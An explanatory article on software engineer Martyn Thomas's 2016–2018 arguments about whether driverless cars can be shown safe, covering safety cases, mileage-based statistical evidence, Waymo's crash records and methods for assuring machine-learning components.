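# Martyn Thomas on driverless cars and whether they can be shown to be safe

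## What did Martyn Thomas say about driverless cars, and when?

Martyn Thomas is a British software engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill people. He took a degree in biochemistry at University College London in 1969, then worked in its computer centre. In 1983 he set up Praxis Systems, which Archives of IT (2018) describes as renowned for using mathematically formal methods to develop commercial software. His clients included NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control. He has also been a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, according to the University of Bath's oration for his honorary doctorate. According to Gresham College's *Professor Martyn Thomas CBE*, he was its first IT Livery Company Professor of Information Technology, from 2015 to 2018. The college has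 offered free public lectures in London for more than 400 years.

Thomas's statements on driverless cars span a little over two years. *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?* (Thomas, 2017), a Gresham lecture of 24 October, gives the fullest account of his views. Two earlier lectures that year, one in January and one on artificial intelligence in June, had introduced some of its ideas. In between, the law firm Gowling WLG interviewed him about cyberattacks on cars and quoted him at length in *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a report for a consortium running British trials of self-driving vehicles.

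The rest is mostly short posts to the System Safety mailing list, where safety engineers debate. In July 2016 the list was discussing Tesla, which had put automated driving into its customers' cars as a "public beta", meaning software still under test. Thomas (2016), in *a public beta phase ???*, recommended a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on what anyone can reasonably conclude from millions of miles of test driving. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld, took Thomas to be asking that the new technology not increase accidents, and thought this too strict. He argued that even speed limiters might fail this test, because some drivers could dawdle to tempt others into overtaking and then speed up. Nobody could prove in advance that limiters would reduce accidents, he said, though in the long run they almost certainly would. Ladkin also wanted conditions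 on the first release, but he expected companies to learn from incidents on the road whatever engineers thought of it. Thomas replied that he still did not like "test-and-fix as a strategy".

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of fatal crash involving an autonomous car*, Thomas called the technology "not yet fit for purpose" and hoped that industry and policymakers would pause and set detailed criteria before testing resumed. His last known comment is from October 2018, when Europe's aviation regulator was consulting on certification rules for air taxis. Thomas asked when anyone would do the same for cars, which had no such requirements. Schaefer (2018), in *Move fast and break things*, replied that California did have regulations for autonomous vehicles. Thomas's views date from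 2016 to 2018, before any company carried the public in driverless cars on a large scale.

### Safety cases and levels of automation

Before a car went on sale, Thomas wanted to see what amounts to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The safety case for a taxi that works in one city would list the hazards (such as a child running out, a failed sensor or a closed lane), explain how the car deals with each, and include the tests, analyses and operating records that support each step of the argument. A reviewer can then challenge any one step without judging the car as a whole.

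Outsiders cannot always find out whether a safety case exists. In October 2025 a member of the System Safety list asked whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had a public, externally verified safety case. Ladkin (2025) wrote in *Waymo cars coming to London* that he did not know. He supposed that California and Arizona had each had their own, and was sure that London would need another.

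The stated conditions depend on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE grades this from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car, and at Level 1 the car can control either the steering or the speed.

| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed in some situations, while the driver watches the road throughout | Tesla's Autopilot |
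| 3 | The car drives in some situations and calls the driver back when it reaches its limits | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for slow motorway traffic |
| 4 | The car drives in some situations and needs nobody to take over while it stays within them | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | The car drives everywhere a person could | None in service; it would have to manage, say, a single-track road in snow |

The "some situations" of Levels 2 to 4 are the car's operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive itself. Level 5 has no such limits. Thomas used the phrase "true driverless cars" only for Level 5, and said they must cope with everything that might happen on a complete journey, including road works, accidents and police directing traffic. People ordinarily use "driverless car" for any car that drives itself with no human ready to take over, which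 includes the Level 4 taxis.

### The lecture of October 2017

Thomas did not oppose driverless cars. Gresham College advertised *Is Society Ready For Driverless Cars?* by saying the cars would "save many lives, destroy many livelihoods", and Thomas discussed the benefits first.

Thomas expected the greatest benefit of driverless cars to be fewer deaths and injuries. More than 1,700 people a year were dying on British roads, and a House of Lords committee had heard evidence that human error caused between 75% and 95% of all accidents. Automation could prevent at most that share of accidents, and may prevent fewer, because software also makes errors. Thomas wondered whether driverless cars might cause more accidents overall, for instance by braking harder than the human driver behind them expected.

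Thomas next said that elderly and disabled people, and anyone else unable or unwilling to drive, could gain a good deal of independence, provided they could afford the car and get in and out of it without help. Access is still a problem. The vehicles now on trial in London cannot take wheelchairs, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), and under current proposals they would run with no driver to help passengers aboard.

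He was more guarded about traffic. The engineering firm Atkins had modelled traffic for the government and found that driverless cars could cut delays, but the result depended heavily on how many of the cars on the road were driverless and how cautiously they drove. In his slides for *Is Society Ready for Driverless Cars?*, Thomas also raised the possibility that empty cars travelling to their next passenger would add to congestion.

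Thomas's most original point about social problems was that people would bully driverless cars. Pedestrians who know that every car will stop have no reason to walk to a crossing and wait for the lights, and human drivers who know that a driverless car will give way have good reason to push in. The more reliably cautious the cars are, the more people gain by exploiting them, until journeys take much longer or cities have to keep people off the roads so that the cars can move. This caution also puts passengers at risk, because anyone can stop the car by standing in front of it, and those inside cannot drive away. Thomas asked how the public would react to the first robbery, rape or murder of a passenger, or to the first driverless car bomb.

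Thomas also discussed job losses, quoting American figures for 2016 that add up to about 2.75 million drivers of heavy trucks, delivery vehicles and taxis. If people summoned cars when needed instead of owning them, factories and garages would lose work too. He saw a legal obstacle in the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver to be in control of the vehicle at all times. A 2016 amendment allowed systems that the driver can override or switch off. Thomas read this as allowing cars up to Level 4 but not Level 5.

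Most of this was conjecture, and he phrased much of it as questions. He had little evidence to draw on. A government scoping study had identified nearly 400 open questions about how people would behave around such cars and had concluded that researchers had neglected the subject. Nine years later, some of his questions remain open. Private hire drivers told the London Assembly Transport Committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods, and its members heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger from assault or coercion.

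### His forecast and the makers' forecasts

According to Thomas, most companies in 2017 planned to have Level 3 or Level 4 cars available between 2019 and 2021 and Level 5 cars around 2025. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected Level 5 cars in production by 2019, and the British government expected driverless cars between 2022 and 2027. But Google had reported that its cars' autonomous systems disengaged 341 times over 424,331 miles on public roads, or about once every 1,240 miles, although the rate was improving each quarter.

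Thomas thought it would take "at least a decade and maybe far longer" to build Level 5 cars and show that they were at least as safe as human drivers in all conditions. But he expected them to "certainly" be on public roads long before that because of hubris, commercial pressure, rivalry between nations and policymakers' weak grasp of the issues. In his slides, he wrote that "money and politics will ensure they arrive sooner".

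He had given a reason for this pessimism the year before, in a post that survives in a reply by Les Chambers, another member of the list (Chambers, 2016, *a public beta phase ???*). He argued that speeding is an offence and the technology to prevent it exists, yet few people would buy a car that could not exceed the limit, and politicians had not required one. He concluded that "manufacturers and the market will decide what is safe enough". Chambers agreed and added that regulation would come slowly because a car crash rarely kills more than a few people, whereas railway safety rules became compulsory after a disaster at Armagh that killed many at once.

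The makers' dates have passed and nobody runs a Level 5 car, so Thomas judged the difficulty of the problem better than they did. The decade he gave runs until October 2027. Level 5 has not arrived prematurely either, at least not as he worded it. Companies did launch Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel, a possibility he barely allowed for in his lecture.

### Level 4 without a driver

Thomas told his audience that "Below Level 5, a human driver needs to be present". The definitions of the day did not say so. In the table of levels that Gowling WLG had printed a month earlier, a Level 4 car requires no intervention from a driver within its specified uses. Thomas's statement holds for someone who buys a Level 4 car to go wherever they like, because sooner or later a journey will take the car outside those uses partway through, and somebody aboard will have to drive. A taxi company, however,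 can decline any trip that would go outside those uses, so its cars never need a driver on board.

Thomas had considered such limits and dismissed them, saying it would not be practical to bar driverless cars from snow or heavy rain, motorway road works or single-track roads. He therefore held that the safety standard must in principle apply to all roads and conditions, which makes it far harder to meet.

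Waymo has built its business on such limits. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that the company provides more than half a million rides a week and claims far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas in the United States, of which only five had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Ladkin was sure that Google's two decades of detailed mapping had been important in making this work. Remote staff can still step in when a car is in difficulty, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving".

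Events that month were relevant to both sides of Thomas's claim. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides in every market the same day. Similar incidents in May had been followed by a nationwide pause and a gradual return from late July. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt in the November incidents and no car hit anything. Waymo didn't say when freeway rides would resume, but its service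 on city streets continued.

So a regulator can bar driverless cars from a whole class of road in a day, and Thomas was wrong about that. But he had a point about motorway road works, one of his examples. An operator can plan around snow, which is forecast, and single-track roads, which are mapped. A lane closure, however, may appear overnight, and a car can stay out of it only if it recognises the closure when it gets there. Waymo's cars did not do this reliably, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents, and the remedy was to take them off freeways altogether. Restricting a car to an operating domain makes its safety case easier, because the argument has to cover fewer conditions, but the operator must also prove that the car can tell when it is about to leave the domain.

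In 2017 Thomas thought it certain that many cars would be driving themselves on British roads, "with limited or no human supervision, well before 2027". Britain has moved more slowly than America and China, where several cities have fully driverless passenger services. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee knew of none in Europe and thought London might be first. A permit scheme for these services opened on 15 May 2026. The government issues the permits, and Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that no operator had finished the scheme's first stage in London by early September. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu were preparing services there, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Uber and the British firm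 Wayve had just started one under the older rules for private hire cars, which require a licensed driver in the seat. Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* put its authorised fleet at 15 cars.

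## How many miles of testing would show that a driverless car is safe enough?

No car is perfectly safe, so Thomas thought regulators would have to define "safe enough" before they could license driverless cars. In his October lecture he suggested, as one possible criterion, that a new model should be shown with 99% confidence to be no more dangerous than an average human driver on any road and in any traffic. At that confidence level, a car that just missed the target would pass at most 1% of the time.

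### The human benchmark

Thomas used 1.8 deaths per billion miles as the standard for human drivers. He took the figure from the cars column of a chart of deaths by type of road user, so it appears to count only people who died inside cars, and not the pedestrians and cyclists whom cars hit. It would therefore be too strict a target for a test that counted everyone killed in a driverless car's crashes.

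Thomas admitted that his figures were hard to reconcile. In his slides for the same lecture, he gave human drivers 2 to 3 fatal accidents per billion miles, which is higher than his figure for deaths. The difference between deaths and accidents does not explain the gap, because a count of deaths should be slightly higher than a count of fatal accidents. Britain had 1,616 fatal accidents in 2015, and 1,730 people died in them.

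### How far a car must drive without a death

Thomas had explained the arithmetic nine months earlier, in a lecture on safety-critical software. Suppose that deaths happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then e^(-rN), where e is about 2.718. A tester who wants confidence C must choose N so that a car exactly at the target rate would get that far without a death only 1 − C of the time. Setting e^(-rN) equal to 1 − C gives

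N = −ln(1 − C) / r

The required distance is 3/r for 95% confidence and 4.6/r for 99%. So the car has to drive, without killing anyone, the distance in which human drivers would kill three people on average (4.6 for 99% confidence).

Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, stated the rule in hours. To show that a program fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, testers must run it without a failure for 46,000 hours for 99% confidence, or 10,000 hours for 50%. The formula gives 6,930 hours for 50%, which Thomas rounded up as an engineer's rule of thumb. He used the rule to separate targets that testing can verify from those it cannot. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which engineers could feasibly test. Aircraft certification guidance asks for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing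 that would take about 500,000 years of failure-free running.

For cars, the formula gives these distances on Thomas's benchmark and on the most lenient figure in his slides, treating each fatal accident as one death:

| Evidence | At 1.8 deaths per billion miles | At 3 deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% confidence, no deaths | 385 million miles | 231 million miles |
| 95% confidence, no deaths | 1.66 billion miles | 1.00 billion miles |
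| 99% confidence, no deaths | 2.56 billion miles | 1.54 billion miles |
| 99% confidence, one death | 3.69 billion miles | 2.21 billion miles |

One death during the test would add more than a billion miles to it, at the death rate Thomas uses. Cars safer than human drivers would also often fail. A car half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 10% chance of completing the 2.56 billion miles without a death, and a car a tenth as deadly would fail more than a third of the time. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, that testers record every failure and that nobody changes the software, which the next section discusses.

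Thomas also concluded from his rule that a program which has run for a year without failing has only even odds of getting through the next year. This does not follow from the bound above, which limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. A forecast also depends on which failure rates seemed likely before the run began. If every rate seemed equally likely, the chance of surviving a second period as long as the first is exactly one half. Engineers who had good reason to expect a low rate can give better odds.

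### The RAND study and its critics

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), the RAND report on which Thomas relied, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to American figures. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013. For every 100 million miles driven, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which comes to about 22 million miles a year. This was generous, since Google's fleet then had 55 cars. The table shows how many miles each kind of claim would need and, in brackets, how long this fleet would take to drive them.

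| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the car is in fact 20% better (95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

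To measure a death rate to within 20%, a tester has to record about 96 deaths, which is why the test takes the 8.8 billion miles. Small improvements take longest to detect. Showing that a car is 5% better than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. On Thomas's stricter benchmark, the same fleet would have to drive for 76 years without a death to give 95% confidence, and for 117 years to give 99%.

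Thomas quoted at length from Kalra and Paddock, who concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They also pointed out that the safety of human drivers changes over time. The American death rate had been higher in 1994, at 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car that is as safe as today's drivers may not be as safe as drivers in ten years' time.

The System Safety list discussed the study in December 2025, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Derek Jones (2025), who writes on software engineering, said that Kalra and Paddock seemed to have decided on a conclusion and then picked numbers to support it. He also complained, wrongly, that they had not connected their numbers to human accidents. Their benchmarks are the national counts of deaths, injuries and crashes divided by the miles Americans drove. Jones had a better objection to the 400-year figure, which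 he called "just silly". He asked why the study assumed only 100 cars. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and that Tesla was selling more than a million cars a year.

Lorenzo Strigini (2025), of the Centre for Software Reliability in London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what would justify allowing mass use, which is a separate question from whether cars already in mass use have proved safe enough. He compared it with aviation, where the regulator can see afterwards that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but at certification has to judge whether a new type will be one of the rare bad ones. Jones's fleet could supply its 8.8 billion miles only if somebody had already allowed 100,000 cars onto the roads. Using Teslas with a driver watching doesn't solve this problem either,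 because the driver may prevent crashes that the car would have had alone.

Ladkin (2025) did not think the questions or the calculations were out of date, and noted that researchers had reached the same conclusion about aircraft nearly a quarter of a century before RAND. One of them, Strigini, had a reservation about the RAND approach because it treats mileage as the only evidence. Everyone who builds a driverless car takes precautions that give some grounds for confidence before it drives at all, so Strigini prefers to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

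An invented example shows how much an engineer's confidence before testing affects their confidence afterwards. Suppose a new car is either five times safer than human drivers or five times more dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. At Thomas's benchmark, the safer car would do this 96% of the time and the dangerous one 41% of the time. An engineer who began 50% sure that the car was the safer kind should now be 70% sure, a smaller increase than good design evidence could have justified. One who had reason to begin 90% sure should now be 96% sure.

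### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Within days of hearing about the RAND report, list members discussed a way to shorten the test. Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes rather than deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

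Bishop's figure of a million miles also depends on the cars having no crashes. Google's cars had already had 11 in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to need a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. But the principle was sound, because crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a tester learns about them far sooner.

Waymo's researchers were able to publish statistical conclusions about safety after 7.1 million miles because the difference between its cars and human drivers was so large. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. RAND's longer distances were for cars only 20% better than human drivers. Paddock seems to have underrated the effect of the size of the difference when she told Automotive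 Fleet that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

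Waymo takes its crash data from reports that federal regulators require, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because they fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

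However, Phil Koopman (2025), author of *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, warned the mailing list that human crash rates vary with so many factors that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one as their benchmark. It therefore helps that outsiders have made the comparison in another way. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. To be cautious, they kept the cases they were unsure about, and they counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had over 222 billion miles in the same places.

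The two analyses agree on the percentage reduction in injury crashes but differ widely on the underlying rates. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and some from its weighting towards the districts it serves, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. They also counted fewer Waymo crashes, because they left out those they thought nobody would have reported. Both methods find a large reduction, which is better evidence than either result alone. The size of the benefit in a single city is less certain. For crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and none in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

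They also had some evidence on Thomas's worry that driverless cars would brake hard and get hit from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven ones, but with only 13 such crashes, the difference could just barely be chance.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's sample, 31 were empty, and those crashes were less likely to hurt anyone. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anybody is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82% too. Another possible explanation is that its cars are newer than most. To test this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of recent model years. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

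None of this evidence fully meets Thomas's criterion. He wanted an average human driver as the standard, and Waymo has clearly beaten that standard for injuries. Teoh and colleagues caution that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Thomas also wanted the comparison to cover all conditions, but Waymo's covers only city streets in places with almost no snow. It also doesn't cover other companies, which do not publish the comparable mileage that outsiders would need to work out their crash rates.

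### Deaths

Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The expected number of deaths in 271.3 million miles depends heavily on the benchmark. At Thomas's 1.8 per billion miles, it is about 0.5, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would more likely than not have killed nobody. At RAND's American rate, it is about three. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over their 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion. That rate is higher partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, and it puts the figure at about six.

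They found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. But even at 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average over that distance, and none about a third of the time. The article *robotaxi services compete on price and safety records* reports that federal records since 2021 now list two deaths in incidents involving Waymo cars, but does not say who was to blame. On the benchmark that predicts six fatal crashes, a fleet could have at most one to pass at 95% confidence, and none to pass at Thomas's 99%. So on every benchmark, it remains unclear whether the cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

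Serious injuries fell by more than injuries in general, which gives some reason to expect fewer deaths too. If Waymo's cars had few crashes but terrible ones, serious injuries would have fallen by less. The inference is weaker for events that have not happened yet, such as a faulty update or a cyberattack that affects a whole fleet at once. Either might kill many people with no earlier sign in the injury figures.

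Mileage is now growing faster than RAND foresaw. Waymo's cars had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million of them in the previous three months (Waymo, 2026). RAND's hypothetical fleet would have needed more than two years to drive that 50 million. Even without speeding up, Waymo would pass 1.66 billion miles in about seven years. Jones was right that a large fleet greatly shortens the centuries of testing that RAND calculated.

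### Evidence before release

But those miles were driven after release, and Thomas was asking about evidence before it. In 2020, when Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver. RAND's minimum for injuries alone was 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo had too few driverless miles to base its case for starting on a statistical record of them.

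Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check made after deployment, and says that it decides beforehand, through its safety case, whether a car is safe enough. Simulation can provide some of the evidence for that decision. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it cannot reveal new mistakes that only software would make, since the crashes all came from human driving.

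Kalra and Paddock did not think that simulation and other methods would remove the uncertainty before release. They recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as results came in. For injuries, a pilot is a reasonable compromise. Human drivers would injure about three people in the 3.9 million miles given by the failure-free formula, so a regulator can learn whether a car is much worse than a human driver while exposing few people to harm. For deaths, the equivalent pilot is hundreds of millions of miles long at the death rate RAND used and well over a billion at the rate Thomas used.

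Strigini mentioned another RAND report in favour of early adoption, even though safety is hard to prove, because the sooner the cars are in use, the sooner they may become much safer than human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study to the same effect. Strigini's ethical reservation was that today's road users would be taking risks for the benefit of future ones.

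## Can a car be shown to be safe when its software learns and keeps changing?

Failure-free miles are evidence of safety only under three assumptions, which Thomas set out in his January lecture. Future conditions must match those of the test, testers must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and the software must not have changed. He called these assumptions "onerous" and argued that a developer who cannot justify all of them cannot use a failure-free record to claim high reliability.

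A car company's test miles may not match the conditions its cars later face. The company might collect its miles in Phoenix, where it seldom rains, and then open in London. Even if it stays in Phoenix, conditions may change. If Thomas was right that pedestrians will learn to step out in front of driverless cars, the test miles were driven before they had learned to do so.

Dangerous failures are hard to count when they don't cause a collision. A car that mistakes a red light for a green one and crosses an empty junction may log an ordinary crossing, because the log relies on the same faulty perception. A software update that helps the car recognise cyclists might also make it slower to recognise motorcyclists, and driving records from before the update would not show this.

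### Why proving the code is not enough

Driverless cars depend on machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In his June lecture, *Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas (2017) took a list of unsolved problems from a report the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had published that April. They included how to get an explanation that people can follow, how to verify a learned system, and how to protect it from cyberattack. He promised to consider in October what these problems meant for driverless cars.

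In his October lecture, Thomas spent one sentence on explanation, saying that even the developers of a learned system may be unable to understand why it behaved as it did, and referred his audience to his June lecture for the details. But in June he had mostly relied on Alan Turing's 1950 remark that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Thomas did not work through the argument in either lecture, though his description of a neural network, the most common kind of learned model, contains what the argument needs.

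A network consists of many simple units. Each takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies them by weights w₁ to wₙ, adds a constant b and applies a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The code that runs the network is short, and it is the same whether the network recognises pedestrians or handwriting. Training sets the weights, of which there may be millions, and these determine what the network recognises. Proving the code correct would show that the car calculates correctly, but not that it will recognise a pedestrian.

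Contributors to the System Safety list had raised this issue a year earlier. Bertrand Ricque, an engineer at the French defence company Sagem, argued that safety comes from looking for bugs, not from mileage. He said that a program that ignored the special rule for leap years at the turn of a century would run perfectly from 2001 to 2099. Mike Ellims replied that this was only partly true, because even a network with perfect code is only as dependable as its training and test data. The next day, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) asked what a safety case based on testing a machine learning system would have to assume.

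Thomas's three assumptions are part of the answer. A learned system adds others: that the training and test examples represent the roads where the car will drive, that people labelled them correctly, and that none of the test examples were used in training.

Thomas told Gowling WLG that software developers in general should routinely use mathematically rigorous methods to specify their software and prove that it has the properties it should have. But a proof needs a specification, and nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels, which is why developers use machine learning.

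Engineers can prove the narrower claim that, for a given picture the network classifies correctly, no change below a certain size, such as a little added fog, would alter its answer. According to Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, these techniques do not yet scale to the networks that many industries use, and a mathematically small change may not correspond to anything meaningful on the road. The proofs also cover only scenes close to the tested pictures. So Thomas was right about the difficulty, but his preferred remedy doesn't cover the part of the car where the difficulty is greatest.

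A tester can count crashes without knowing their causes, so the lack of explanations matters less for deciding whether a car is safe enough than for repairing its software. A programmer who finds the faulty line behind a crash can show that the new line removes the fault, but after retraining a network on scenes like the crash, they can show only that it now does better on the scenes they tried.

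### "Essentially a new vehicle"

Thomas expected a driverless car to contain well over 100 million lines of software with many thousands of errors, and to need updates about as often as Microsoft's products do. Recalling whole fleets to garages would be impractical, so the updates would have to be sent over a network. He told Gowling WLG that a car with one changed line of code is "essentially a new vehicle" and logically needs certifying again. He said that full retesting would make it "completely unfeasible to ever update the software".

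Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death. At the American death rate that RAND used, this gives 66% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. The engineers then discover that the cars are slow to detect wheelchair users at night, and they retrain the perception network to fix this. If the regulator treats the retrained car as a new vehicle, the earlier miles no longer count. At the pace of Waymo's fleet in early 2026, the company would need six months to drive another 100 million miles, and in the meantime it would have to park its cars or run them with a known defect. If the regulator keeps counting the old miles, it is trusting that the retraining did not make the cars less safe in other ways.

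Thomas had said in January that old evidence still counts after a change only if the developer can prove that the change cannot affect the failure rate. A developer may be able to prove this for the passengers' music system, if the designers have kept it separate from the driving system, but cannot prove it for a retrained network, because retraining can change any of the weights.

Large fleets have made the dilemma less severe for injuries, though not for deaths. A company that drove as much as Waymo and updated its software every month would drive about 17 million miles with each version. On Waymo's figures, its cars would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance and human drivers about 63. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would find out within weeks, but only after releasing it. Human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance,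 so the company would learn almost nothing about deaths before releasing the next version.

### York's method for learned components

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York have a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building a safety case for a learned component. They illustrate it with an invented example, a network that detects stop signs, and the numbers below come from that example.

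The engineers first set out what the car needs from its detector, which must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames. They then translate these needs into a score that developers can measure on test pictures, and require the network to reach it in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when the sign is partly hidden.

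Next they check that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example there are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the engineers add artificial ones. They record why they chose a particular model and how they trained it, then test it on a separate set of pictures weighted towards hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Finally they test the network again on the car's own computer, which may store the weights less precisely, and monitor it in use. They repeat this last stage for every update.

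The method is useful because it gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, such as the 95% figure. A detector could find signs in 95% of all frames and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame, perhaps because ivy covers it. The requirement protects people only if the detector meets it for each sign separately.

AMLAS assumes that the car's hazards have already been identified correctly and its operating domain described completely. Paterson and colleagues say researchers are still working on how to show that such a description is complete. They also leave open how to set precise safety targets for learned components, justify the choice of data, and monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

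The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples to perceive or predict, which limits its use for newer designs. Some developers, including Wayve, train an end-to-end model, which goes from camera images to driving decisions without separately programmed stages. Such a model need not contain a stop-sign detector to which engineers could apply the 95% requirement. They can still test whether the car stops at signs, but that means testing the whole car, with all the problems of using mileage to show safety.

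### Independent safety monitors

Another approach is to rely less on the learned software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote template safety cases for Britain's defence laboratory in which simpler software monitors the learned part and takes over if necessary. One guard detects conditions, such as fog, in which the network performs badly. Another checks the network itself, for instance by altering the picture slightly to see whether the output changes. A third checks the car's behaviour against fixed limits, such as a maximum speed for the weather. If a guard finds a problem, the car may switch to other sensors, or slow down and stop. The team keeps machine learning out of the guards in their example because it might make them impossible to verify.

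Thomas's proofs could be applied to such a monitor. In January he had called interesting an analysis by Bev Littlewood and John Rushby of systems that pair a complex channel with a simple one that is "possibly perfect". They found, roughly, that the chance of both failing together is at most the complex channel's chance of failure multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any flaw. If the learned driver made a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles, and engineers were 99% sure that the monitor was flawless, the pair would fail at most once in 10 million miles.

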